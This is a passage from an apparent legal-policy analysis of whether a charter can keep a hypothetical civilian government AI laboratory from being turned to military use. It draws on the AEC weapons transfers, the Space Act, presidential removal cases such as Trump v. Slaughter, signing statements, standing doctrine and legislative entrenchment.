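Truman authorized the 1951 transfer without consulting the AEC and told its chairman, Gordon Dean, afterward, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy. An AEC paper quotes Dean's view that the transfer was the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the weapons reserve. Belk forwarded the paper to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

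The 1955 division of custody proved hard to maintain. Eisenhower wanted civilians to keep control of any bomb larger than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, so the AEC had to post custodians at bomber bases and on ships. The military complained that this slowed its preparations, and in 1956 the two sides agreed to let military officers act as the AEC's custodians. The commander of a bomber base could then hold its largest bombs on the AEC's behalf, even though AEC custody was meant to keep them out of military hands.

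Eisenhower also approved an automatic transfer in April 1956. If one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency, every finished weapon the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still held would pass to the military. The AEC's agreement with the Defense Department required the military to return the weapons promptly after the emergency, but commanders could decide when it was over. In 1960 a new agreement ended the automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority.

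By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or about 6 percent of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up because the arrangement no longer served a practical purpose. The change would eliminate 36 positions and save $293,000 a year.

The president transferred atomic weapons to the military under the Atomic Energy Commission's own charter, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In April 1950 the Defense Department's general counsel concluded that the president could order the transfers and that no law stopped the department from receiving the weapons. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 and kept this power almost unchanged.

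Civilian custody would have been hard to keep even without the clause, because missiles had to have their warheads mounted in advance and the time for decisions in a crisis had shrunk from hours to minutes. If the law had forbidden transfers, Congress might well have changed it in 1950, but it would have had to vote, and it might have set a limit or an end date. Under section 6, each president could act alone, and transfers stayed in force without renewal, unlike the Public Health Service's military status, which expired in 1952 because it was not renewed.

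The AEC's history is only a partial guide to the example laboratory's future. The AEC's charter put civilians in charge of a program that designed and built weapons from the beginning. Civilians also kept the most important power, because only the president could authorize the use of the bombs, apart from limited advance permission for air defense. The laboratory's charter instead limits its work to civilian purposes, and a transfer to the military would defeat that limit even if a civilian president supervised every project.

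### The Space Act's movable boundary

The law that created NASA reserves some space work for the Defense Department. The U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose* describes this work as activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons development, military operations or national defense. The president decides which agency is responsible for a given activity. If NASA's head and the defense secretary cannot settle a dispute over their responsibilities, either can take it to the president, whose decision is final.

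Under this clause, the president can change the boundary between NASA's work and the Pentagon's without a war or an emergency, and so give the Pentagon a project that NASA considers its own. It is not a conversion clause in the usual sense, because NASA itself is not transferred to the military.

The Act also leaves room for NASA to do military work. It lists sharing discoveries of military value with defense agencies among the space program's aims, and the space shuttle flew several classified missions for the Pentagon in the 1980s. The word "primarily" helps permit such work, because a project can serve the military and still have a mainly civilian purpose.

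The same word would cause trouble for the laboratory's model that predicts fog over airfields, because the Air Force could claim that the model is primarily for planning strikes rather than for airlines, as the director could maintain. Under a clause like the Space Act's, the president would decide, and a court would probably accept the decision.

### Three clauses for the example laboratory

A transfer clause modeled on the Coast Guard's might read, "When the President directs, the Laboratory shall operate as part of the Defense Department until the President returns it."

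A clause modeled on the Space Act to separate military projects from civilian ones might read, "The Defense Department shall direct any Laboratory project primarily associated with military operations. The President decides which projects those are."

A loan clause could start from NOAA's law and add stricter limits: "After Congress declares war, the President may lend the Defense Department up to 1,000 of the Laboratory's own chips for 90 days. The loan includes no models, data or staff. Only Congress may extend it."

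Suppose a foreign power attacks American bases while the laboratory still owns 4,000 chips and rents another 12,000. The table shows what each clause would let the president give the military that day.

| | Transfer clause | Sorting clause | Loan clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Congress declares war | The whole laboratory | The fog project | Nothing |
| After Congress declares war | The whole laboratory | The fog project | Up to 1,000 chips |
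| Model weights | All of them | The fog model's | None |
| End of military control | When the president chooses | When the president chooses | After 90 days, unless Congress extends it |

Under the transfer clause, Pentagon officials could cancel the climate work within hours and assign the computers to targeting. Reassigning the scientists would be harder because they could resign, which members of the Coast Guard generally cannot do.

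The sorting clause would not affect most of the laboratory. But the president could have used it a year before the attack, and could later find that other projects were also primarily military.

The loan clause would do the least damage. If the laboratory were starting its 90-day training run on all 16,000 chips, losing 1,000 of them for the length of the loan would stretch the run to about 96 days.

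The loan clause's weak point is its trigger, a declared war. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, but it has not declared war since 1942, so a president could not have used the clause in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq. If the drafter made the trigger a national emergency instead, the president could invoke the clause without Congress.

### A limited clause or silence

The alternative is a charter that bans military use and does not mention war. The AEC's history is the best argument for that choice. Once a charter allows transfers to the military, officials can use that power repeatedly, and each transfer makes the next one look routine. A conversion clause might also discourage foreign partners such as the laboratory's Canadian institute, which may not want to help build a reserve military computer. If a war required the laboratory, Congress could pass a law to transfer it,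 possibly within days.

But the general emergency laws would still apply to a laboratory whose charter did not mention war. The president's lawyers would cite the Defense Production Act and argue that Congress had written the ban for peacetime and never considered an attack. A clause that let the military borrow only 1,000 chips for 90 days would rebut that argument by showing that Congress had considered war. Justice Clark voted against Truman in the steel case because Truman had ignored the procedures Congress had set for that kind of crisis. A president who took the whole laboratory despite the loan clause would be open to the same objection.

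A limited clause would also give officials a lawful option on the first day of an emergency. Without one, they might take over the entire program and defend the decision in court later.

The limited loan clause seems slightly better than silence, but only if it states that the loan is the military's only way to use the laboratory. Otherwise, the government could borrow the 1,000 chips under the charter and use the Defense Production Act to seek the other 3,000. Silence is much safer than the transfer clause or the sorting clause, because both let the president decide how much control the military gets. Neither silence nor the loan clause would protect the 12,000 rented chips.

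## Whether a statute can bind a later president

A charter that bans military use and has no conversion clause does not authorize the president to override it. A president who wants the laboratory anyway could replace the officials who enforce the ban, interpret it narrowly, claim that it is unconstitutional, or act before a court can rule. Presidents have tried all of these against other statutes, with mixed success.

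### Replacing the officials who enforce the firewall

A firewall works only if someone refuses a forbidden request. Congress has often tried to protect officials who might have to refuse a president by allowing their dismissal only "for cause", meaning for a good reason. The usual model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute lets the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved none of the president's executive power.

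In March 2025 President Trump fired two Federal Trade Commission members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss the subordinates who exercise it. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Constitution does not mention a power to dismiss officials. The Court inferred that power from the structure of the executive branch and from the way the First Congress set up the first departments in 1789.

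The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep her in office during the lawsuit, because he had probably denied her the required explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority also accepted the limit on removing governors as constitutional. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of full presidential control.

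*Slaughter* makes little difference to the example laboratory as currently set up, because the president could already dismiss the department's secretary at will and the laboratory's director works for the contractor. The decision matters if Congress tries to add protection. Suppose the charter creates a board of seven scientists inside the department, lets the president remove them only for cause, and requires their consent before any other agency uses the laboratory. The Air Force asks to use the laboratory, the board refuses, and the president fires all seven members.

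The scientists would argue that a research laboratory regulates no one. Roberts relied on the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against businesses and sue in court. The scientists' board has none of these powers. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". He also acknowledged that some bodies chartered by Congress, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, have no executive power. Justice Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, but it had five votes.

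The government would reply by citing *Myers v. United States* (1926), which Roberts treated as the foundation of his ruling. In that case, the Court let President Wilson fire the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Running a laboratory, like running a post office, means managing federal staff and property under a statute. The board's veto weakens its position further, because deciding which agencies may use a government laboratory looks like part of the president's "general administrative control". The board would be useless without the veto, but the veto is also the best evidence that its members exercise executive power.

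The scientists would therefore probably lose. The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on a tradition dating to 1791, and a government AI laboratory has no comparable history. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, but a laboratory that makes forecasts for farmers and airlines does much more than advise Congress. The board would have a better case if it ran a nonprofit corporation outside the department, particularly if the president did not appoint most of its members.

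When the Court has found a removal protection unconstitutional, it has usually struck out only that provision and kept the rest of the statute. If it did so here, the law would still require the board's consent, but the president could replace the board with seven people willing to give it.

How far the ruling applies below the top of an agency is unsettled. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not address lower-ranking officers or civil service protections. The Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's broad language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. The laboratory's 240 scientists work for the contractor, so the president could not fire them directly under any reading of the ruling. The department could still press the contractor to move them, or hire a different contractor when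 the contract ended.

Congress has also used weaker protections that depend on a president's self-restraint. *At the Mercy of Presidential Self-Restraint* (Greenberg and Dearborn, 2025) describes several. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but the senators who supported it knew that a president could end it at any time, and Trump fired James Comey with more than six years left. The law requires a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to have held certain posts, but lets the president waive the requirement, as Trump did in 2025. He also fired a group of inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A ten-year term for the laboratory's director would therefore make a dismissal embarrassing but would not prevent it.

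A new department head inherits the old one's legal duties, which limits what a president gains by firing people. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the postmaster general had refused to pay a mail contractor the full amount Congress had ordered. The Supreme Court held that the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out does not include a power to forbid carrying them out. Attorney General Caleb Cushing similarly advised in 1854 that when laws define what a department head must do and how, "there the President's discretion stops." *Signing Statements*, a 2007 law review article by Fisher, collects many such rulings.

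Although *Slaughter* makes each dismissal lawful, the president may also have to replace several officials before finding one who will comply. In October 1973, President Nixon lost an attorney general and a deputy attorney general in one evening before he found an official who would fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

### Reading the charter narrowly

A president who wants to avoid a public fight could leave everyone in place and ask the department's lawyers to interpret "military purpose." The work would then go ahead under an interagency agreement, a contract in which one part of the government pays another for services. The Economy Act of 1932 allows these agreements if the buying agency has the money, the supplying agency can do the work, and a private company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. The Energy Department's national laboratories regularly do paid work for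 the Pentagon.

The Economy Act would not authorize anything the charter forbids, since a department is hardly "able" to provide work it may not lawfully do. The dispute would be over what the charter forbids. The laboratory's model for predicting fog over airfields shows how officials could gradually stretch the charter's wording.

| Year | What the Air Force buys | Price | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
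| 1 | Fog forecasts for its bases in the United States | $4 million | Safer training flights |
| 2 | Forecasts for foreign airfields where its planes might land | $15 million | Disaster relief |
| 3 | Forecasts for every airfield in the world | $40 million | Aviation weather |

A careful lawyer could defend the first agreement, because all pilots want to land safely. The third gives the Air Force what it needs to plan strikes, but formally it only extends the second. If the laboratory's budget is $200 million, the Air Force now pays for a fifth of it, and ending the arrangement would force the director to lay people off. If anyone objected, the department's lawyers could still argue that receiving a forecast is not using the laboratory.

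The Air Force could also borrow the laboratory's staff if the laboratory counted as a federally funded research center. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies take on employees of these centers for up to two years at a time, if the employees agree. Six of the laboratory's best modelers could then build a similar model at an air base, outside the laboratory that the charter protects.

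If the department's lawyers resisted, the Pentagon could take the disagreement to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that settles legal disputes inside the executive branch. By custom, the executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. Judges would not treat them as binding, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. A judge might well find that the third agreement had a military purpose, but only if someone brought a case.

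Narrow reading of the charter is probably the most serious of the four threats, because nobody has to admit to breaking the law. The charter's wording limits how far such a reading can go. Lawyers can argue for years about a word like "purpose", but they would have much less to argue about if the charter barred the Defense Department from paying for any of the laboratory's work.

### The commander-in-chief argument

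A president can go further and claim that the firewall is unconstitutional. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. In the strongest version of the argument, Congress may decide whether to fund a war but may not tell the president how to fight it. By that reasoning, a law that kept the president from using the laboratory's computers to help stop an ongoing attack would interfere with command.

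The Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for the armed forces and regulate the government's property, all of which are closely relevant to the laboratory. If Congress may refuse to buy the Air Force a supercomputer, it may presumably buy one that only climate scientists may use. The steel seizure case supports the same conclusion, since the Supreme Court refused to let a president use a war abroad to justify taking over private industry at home.

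Courts were applying statutory limits to military action by 1804. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The executive instructed captains to seize ships sailing from French ports too. Captain George Little obeyed and seized one, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made him pay damages because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Two years later Colonel William Smith, on trial for helping a private military expedition against Spain, said that the president had approved it. According to Fisher, the court replied that a president "cannot control the statute, nor dispense with its execution", though the jury acquitted Smith.

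In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about military trials at Guantánamo Bay, the Supreme Court wrote that a president may not disregard limits that Congress, properly using its own war powers, has placed on his powers. The commander-in-chief argument is therefore weak against a peacetime ban on using a civilian laboratory. It would be strongest during an actual invasion, when judges would be least willing to block the president.

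### The exclusive-means clause and warrantless surveillance

The most important modern test of the argument, which began in secret, involved the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed the act in 1978 after investigations into decades of domestic spying. It generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. An exclusive-means clause made this act and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the only lawful ways to carry out such surveillance.

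Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders. After the public learned of the program in December 2005, the Justice Department published two main defenses. The first was that Congress had implicitly allowed the surveillance by authorizing military force against those responsible for the attacks. The second was that if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 did forbid the program, the law was unconstitutional as applied to wartime intelligence.

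The government put the program under the special court's supervision in January 2007, more than five years after it began. In 2008, Congress responded to the argument that it had implicitly permitted the program by requiring an express law for any further exception. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the original program was legal.

An exclusive-means clause attached to the loan clause for 1,000 chips would similarly help the laboratory by making it harder for the president's lawyers to argue that a later vote to authorize a war had also opened the laboratory to the government. They could still call the clause unconstitutional, and the surveillance program shows that officials can ignore such a clause for years if they keep their work secret.

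### Signing statements

The president can also object to a firewall when signing it into law, by issuing a signing statement. This document comments on the bill and sometimes lists the parts the administration will not treat as binding. On December 30, 2005, Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in American custody. He wrote that the executive branch would interpret the ban consistently with his authority "to supervise the unitary executive branch and as Commander in Chief". This left him room to disobey the ban without openly saying he would. Fisher cites a Boston Globe count of more than 750 laws that Bush had claimed authority to disobey.

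A signing statement cannot change the law. In 1971, Nixon signed a bill that included a call for the withdrawal of American troops from Southeast Asia, and declared that provision "without binding force or effect". A federal court said the next year that the provision was binding law and that no statement of his could change that, but added that Congress had left him very wide discretion in carrying it out. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration ordered agencies to ignore a law that let an arm of Congress delay disputed government contracts. The administration lost in court, and one panel of judges pointed out that the Constitution gives a president no power to cut out parts of a bill he has signed.

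In 2007, Bush's Justice Department concluded that six CIA interrogation techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation, complied with the detainee law. It reached this conclusion by interpreting the law's ban, so it did not need to call the law unconstitutional. The constitutional claim could still support such an interpretation because, as the Office of Legal Counsel's 1996 memorandum explained, the executive branch tries to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems. A president who insists that a firewall threatens his military powers therefore gives his lawyers a reason to interpret it narrowly.

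If a president signed the laboratory's charter with a statement like Bush's, the statement would have no immediate effect. Ten years later, a lawyer in the department could cite it as evidence that the executive had never accepted that the ban applied in wartime. A court would give the statement little weight, since Congress had passed only the charter's text. It would matter more inside the government, where the lawyer's advice might be final.

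### The Presidential Records Act opinion of 2026

The Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Watergate, makes a president's official papers public property and requires the White House to preserve them. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act*, which concluded that the president no longer had to comply. It held that the whole Act is unconstitutional because it exceeds Congress's powers and increases them at the expense of the executive. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* pointed out that earlier presidents had traditionally obeyed the Act without serious objection.

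Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on May 20 Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted them a preliminary injunction in *American Historical Association v. Trump*. He found that the White House's new guidance on records probably violated the Act and that the Act gave the president no basis for disregarding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The order took effect on May 26. CBS News reported that it binds White House staff, including the chief of staff and the National Security Council, but not Trump or Vice President Vance.

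The government appealed, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard arguments on October 16. They pressed the government's lawyer to explain where the president's authority over his papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court had not ruled by early December. Michael Edney, a former Justice Department lawyer, told NPR that he thought the administration wanted the Supreme Court to settle the question while the administration's own lawyers could argue the case (*Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026).

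The opinion's reasoning does not transfer well to a laboratory. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress cannot regulate the presidency as it regulates the agencies it creates, because it did not create the presidency. Congress does create the laboratory, so by the same logic it should have much more control over the laboratory's machines and mission than over a president's notes.

A 52-page opinion was enough for the White House to change its practice the next day, and 55 days passed before a court order took effect. In the same way, if the office declared the laboratory's firewall void, the department could open the building to the Air Force the next day.

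### Acting before a court can rule

A federal court can rule on a law only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. *ACLU v. NSA*, a challenge to the NSA's surveillance program, failed for lack of standing. Journalists, scholars and lawyers who regularly spoke with people overseas claimed that the program was illegal. A district judge agreed in August 2006 and ordered the program to stop, but the order never took effect during the appeal. In July 2007, an appeals court dismissed the case two to one because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them in particular. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

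They could not get the proof because the government withheld it under the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government won without showing the report to a judge. When the report became public decades later, it described a badly maintained plane and contained little that looked like a military secret.

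Even plaintiffs who can prove they were surveilled may lose. Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, sued over the same surveillance after the government accidentally sent the charity's lawyers a secret document about it. A district judge ruled for the charity in 2010 based on public evidence, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed people to sue the United States for damages under that part of the law.

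A lawsuit over military use of the example laboratory would have more promising plaintiffs, because the people affected would know what they had lost. The table lists the most likely ones.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor | Has to break the charter or risk its contract | Depends on the department for income and may prefer to stay silent |
| A scientist | Loses a job for refusing the work | A scientist who only disapproves has no injury |
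| The Canadian institute | Loses access to a shared model | The charter may give it no right to that access |
| A farmers' group | Stops receiving forecasts | Must show that the military work caused the loss |
| A member of Congress | Sees the executive ignore the law | Courts usually reject suits by individual members |
| A taxpayer | Pays for forbidden work | Courts almost never hear such suits |

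The civilian department is missing because it could not sue the president it works for. The farmers' group would resemble the plaintiffs in the records case. Judge Bates found that those groups would suffer harm partly because they regularly request presidential records.

A plaintiff with standing still has to get an order quickly. Slaughter won in two lower courts but spent most of her case out of office, because the Supreme Court suspended the order that had reinstated her. Cook kept her post at the Federal Reserve throughout her case. In each case, an interim ruling long before the final one determined whether the official stayed in office during the litigation.

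In this scenario, a president uses all four methods on the laboratory at once. The timetable is based on a judge taking 55 days to stop the work, which is how long an order took to go into effect after the records opinion.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The president dismisses the department's secretary for refusing to help the Air Force, and puts another official in charge |
| 8 | Lawyers conclude that finding missile launchers in satellite images is "remote sensing" and has no military purpose |
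| 9 | The Office of Legal Counsel adds that the firewall would be unconstitutional if it did cover this work |
| 12 | The Air Force signs an interagency agreement, and a 90-day training run starts on all 16,000 chips |
| 14 | The department classifies the project |
| 30 | A scientist who lost her job for refusing to take part sues |
| 85 | A judge orders the laboratory to stop |

The training run has lasted 73 days by then and has 17 left. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so the Air Force would already have a version it could use. If an appeals court paused the judge's order for three weeks, the run would finish. The government might also invoke the state secrets privilege and refuse to say what the model was for, although the scientist could describe her own dismissal without revealing much.

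The president would probably lose the case, because locating missile launchers for the Air Force is plainly military and no court has accepted a general presidential power to ignore limits on federal property. But the ruling would come too late to do much about this project, so it would mostly protect the laboratory from the next one.

### Whether ordinary statutes are worth passing

In *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power*, an essay republished by the Cato Institute, Eddington (2026) argues that only a constitutional amendment, not an ordinary statute, can restrain an unscrupulous president. He writes that a statute that relies on the good faith of the official it restrains is merely a request. He examines three bills. In 1973 Senator Sam Ervin proposed to make the Justice Department independent by protecting the attorney general from dismissal. A 2025 bill would move the U.S.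 Marshals, who guard federal judges, into the judicial branch. A 2026 bill by Representative Jamie Raskin relies mainly on forcing presidents to disclose information, an approach Eddington thinks the records opinion has already defeated.

Seventeen days after the essay appeared, the Court decided *Slaughter*, which confirmed his doubts about Ervin's design. His argument is weaker when applied to the Raskin bill. He treats the records opinion as having nullified the Presidential Records Act, but Judge Bates had ordered the White House staff to obey the Act three weeks before the essay appeared.

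The bills he chose would also restrict the president more than a firewall would. They would take prosecutors or armed officers out of the president's control, or regulate the president's own office. A charter can leave the president in charge of the laboratory and still limit what any president may do with it. A constitutional amendment would be harder to dismiss, but it needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, a disproportionate effort for one laboratory. Government lawyers would also interpret it, as they interpreted the Constitution in the records opinion.

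A statute changes the president's legal position even if he intends to break it. Without a firewall, he could send the Air Force to the laboratory under his ordinary control of the executive branch, and anyone who challenged him would have a weak case. If Congress had enacted one, he would be in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power and would have to show that the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. The statute would also give courts a rule to apply. Fisher notes that judges regularly ordered Nixon's administration to release money it had refused to spend, because they could see from the spending laws what Congress required.

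A statute can also restrain a president without a court ruling, because officials and companies may refuse to take part in something they think is illegal. In March 2004, the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the NSA's surveillance program was legal, and he and other senior officials prepared to resign. President Bush agreed to change part of it. Federal surveillance law had failed to prevent the program, but it gave Comey and his colleagues a reason to resist. Qwest, a telephone company, reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal, though several larger companies cooperated.

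The companies that cooperated in that case turned out to be safe because Congress protected them from lawsuits in 2008. A president can also pardon officials for federal crimes, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Greenberg and Dearborn add that members of Congress increasingly defend a president of their own party rather than the powers of Congress.

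The example laboratory's contractor would still have reason to hesitate. The DPA protects a company from damages when it complies with an order issued under that act, but an interagency agreement or a phone call from the White House is not such an order. A pardon would cover crimes, but it would not block a lawsuit by a scientist the contractor had fired or keep a later administration from ending its business with the contractor. The contractor might run the laboratory for 20 years, under at least three presidents, and a later one could decide to enforce the charter.

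## Whether a statute can bind a later Congress

Congress can open the laboratory to the military by changing the law, whereas a president who ignores the charter breaks it. Like any bill, the change needs only a majority in each house and the president's signature. If the drafters of the charter added, "No later Congress may repeal this ban," a later Congress could repeal that sentence along with the rest.

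### Three cases behind the rule

In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that, for general laws, "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". The case concerned a large tract of land that Georgia's legislature sold in 1795 to speculators who had promised some of the legislators a share. A later legislature canceled the sale, but people who knew nothing of the bribery had already bought parts of the land. The Court still ruled for these buyers, because the sale was a contract and the land had already changed hands. The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, but that ban does not apply to Congress.

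A charter that made the laboratory "perpetually civilian" would not bind a later Congress. In 1890 Congress created Rock Creek Park in Washington, declared the land "perpetually dedicated" to public enjoyment, and charged nearby landowners for the benefit of living next to a park. When a later Congress ordered a fire station built inside the park, the neighbors sued, arguing that they had paid for a permanent park. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), writing that the dedication expressed the will of one Congress, "which does not impose itself upon those to follow in succeeding years."

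*Dorsey v. United States* (2012) extended the rule to laws that only set rules for how Congress words later ones. Under an 1871 statute, a law that reduces a criminal penalty does not apply to earlier crimes unless it "shall so expressly provide". In 2010 Congress shortened the mandatory sentences for crack cocaine without including such a provision. Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams two years before. The old law required at least ten years in prison, while the new one set no minimum for that amount. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the new law covered people sentenced after it took effect, even for earlier crimes. It said Congress may exempt a new law from an old one "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". The four dissenters thought Congress had not implied an exemption, but they agreed that the 1871 statute could not require express words.

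### The case for letting Congress bind itself

Entrenchment is a legislature's attempt to make its law harder for a later legislature to change. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) distinguishes hard entrenchment, which strictly binds a later majority, from soft entrenchment, which only makes it harder for that majority to act. A charter would be hard entrenchment if Congress could repeal it only by a two-thirds vote, and soft entrenchment if it only made repeal slower or more embarrassing.

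Most legal scholars consider hard entrenchment unconstitutional, but in 2002 the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that it is allowed and often useful. The Constitution lists several things Congress may not do, such as punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, and binding later Congresses is not on the list. A government that can bind itself can make promises that others believe. The laboratory's Canadian partner, for example, would share its data more readily if no later Congress could give the Air Force access to it.

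John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made the best-known argument against letting a statute bind later legislatures in a 1995 article, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). They argued that a law later legislatures could not change would work like a constitutional provision, and that Article V of the Constitution sets the only procedure for adding those. Posner and Vermeule answer that Article V governs changes to the Constitution itself, not statutes that happen to be hard to repeal. That seems too literal, because a firewall that no ordinary majority could lift would restrain Congress as firmly as an amendment, even though it might have passed by a bare majority.

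Another reply relies on the clause that lets each house of Congress determine its own rules. If the Congress of 2027 could require a two-thirds vote in 2035, the houses sitting in 2035 would lose part of that power. Doran considers this circular, because the clause does not settle whether the earlier or the later house should prevail. He also finds appeals to majority rule circular, since there is a majority at both dates. But he rejects the argument that Congress may bind its successors because the Constitution does not forbid it, since Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants it.

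Posner and Vermeule also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. They ask why Congress may decide in advance that a law will end but not that it will continue. However, a later majority that dislikes a sunset can renew the law, whereas it could not repeal an entrenched firewall.

Doran's own, more practical argument is that each Congress judges whether it has validly passed a bill, so a later Congress that ignored the two-thirds requirement would treat its repeal as law. Courts sometimes police how Congress legislates, as *Chadha* shows. But a repeal passed by both houses and signed by the president would meet every requirement in the Constitution, and the Court's decisions since 1810 give a judge no reason to demand more.

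Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about the Constitution, a firewall is an awkward candidate for hard entrenchment. Doran names national security as a field where the freedom to change policy seems particularly valuable. Congress could also use the same power to lock the laboratory into military work.

### Why some soft entrenchment lasts

Soft entrenchment lasts as long as later Congresses choose to respect it. In 1871, for example, Congress banned new treaties with Native American tribes, mainly because the House resented the Senate's control over them. Although the ban could not bind anyone, every Congress since has honored it.

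The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped much of federal spending for ten years and required automatic cuts if Congress went over the limits. Congress relaxed the caps in broad budget laws in 2013, 2015 and 2018, which together covered six fiscal years in a row. It did not have to repeal the 2011 act to do so, and members who wanted the rest of each package had to accept the higher caps too.

The difference probably arose because the caps stopped members from spending money they wanted to spend every year, while the treaty ban didn't stop the House from doing anything it wanted to do. A firewall would be like the treaty ban in peacetime, because few members would have any use for a climate laboratory's computers. In a war, more members would want to use them, so the firewall would be more like the spending caps.

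### Clauses that demand an express repeal

A more modest charter might include the clause "A later law changes this section only if it cites this section." Congress could still remove the firewall by majority vote, but it could not do so by accident.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the basic rules for federal agencies, has a similar clause that lets a later statute override certain parts of the act only "to the extent that it does so expressly". The Supreme Court considered the clause in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), a deportation case. A later immigration law let officers supervised by the agency's investigators hold hearings, contrary to the act, and did not mention the clause. The Court upheld the arrangement because the law's text and the debates in Congress made the intention clear, and it refused to make Congress use "magical passwords" to override the act.

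Courts treat these clauses as guides to interpretation because Congress can repeal them at any time. That power includes making a single exception, and the Constitution does not prescribe the wording. The clauses still have some effect. In *Dorsey*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the 1871 statute an "important background principle of interpretation" and looked for clear signs that Congress had meant to depart from it. The similar clause in the National Emergencies Act is therefore probably less strict than its wording suggests. If a charter plainly changed how an emergency ends, a court could well apply the change even without the words the clause requires.

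*Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, an essay on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, defends such clauses against the charge that they are unconstitutional. It argues that citing an earlier law is a small burden that makes Congress notice what it is changing, and that courts impose similar demands themselves, as in the major questions doctrine. The essay found about ten provisions in the U.S. Code that require a later law to "specifically cite" them. One, on money for naval reactor fuel made from low-enriched uranium, provides that even a funding table in a later act does not override it unless the act cites the section. Congress evidently knew that a line in a table might otherwise be enough to override it.

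### How a spending rider overrode a disclosure law

A rider is a provision that Congress attaches to a larger bill, often a spending bill it has to pass to keep the government running. One rider shows how a restriction can lose its force without a vote to repeal it.

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to government records, with exceptions. One exception covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. Senator Patrick Leahy complained that Congress kept creating such statutes without debate, in a few lines of very long bills. His OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, which Congress passed as part of a long spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security, therefore provided that a later statute would qualify only if it cited the exception.

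About two months later, Congress renewed the Tiahrt rider, which restricted the use of federal money for disclosing the government's gun-tracing database. The rider had appeared in spending bills since 2003, and the new version did not cite the exception. People who wanted the data argued that the rider therefore no longer justified withholding it.

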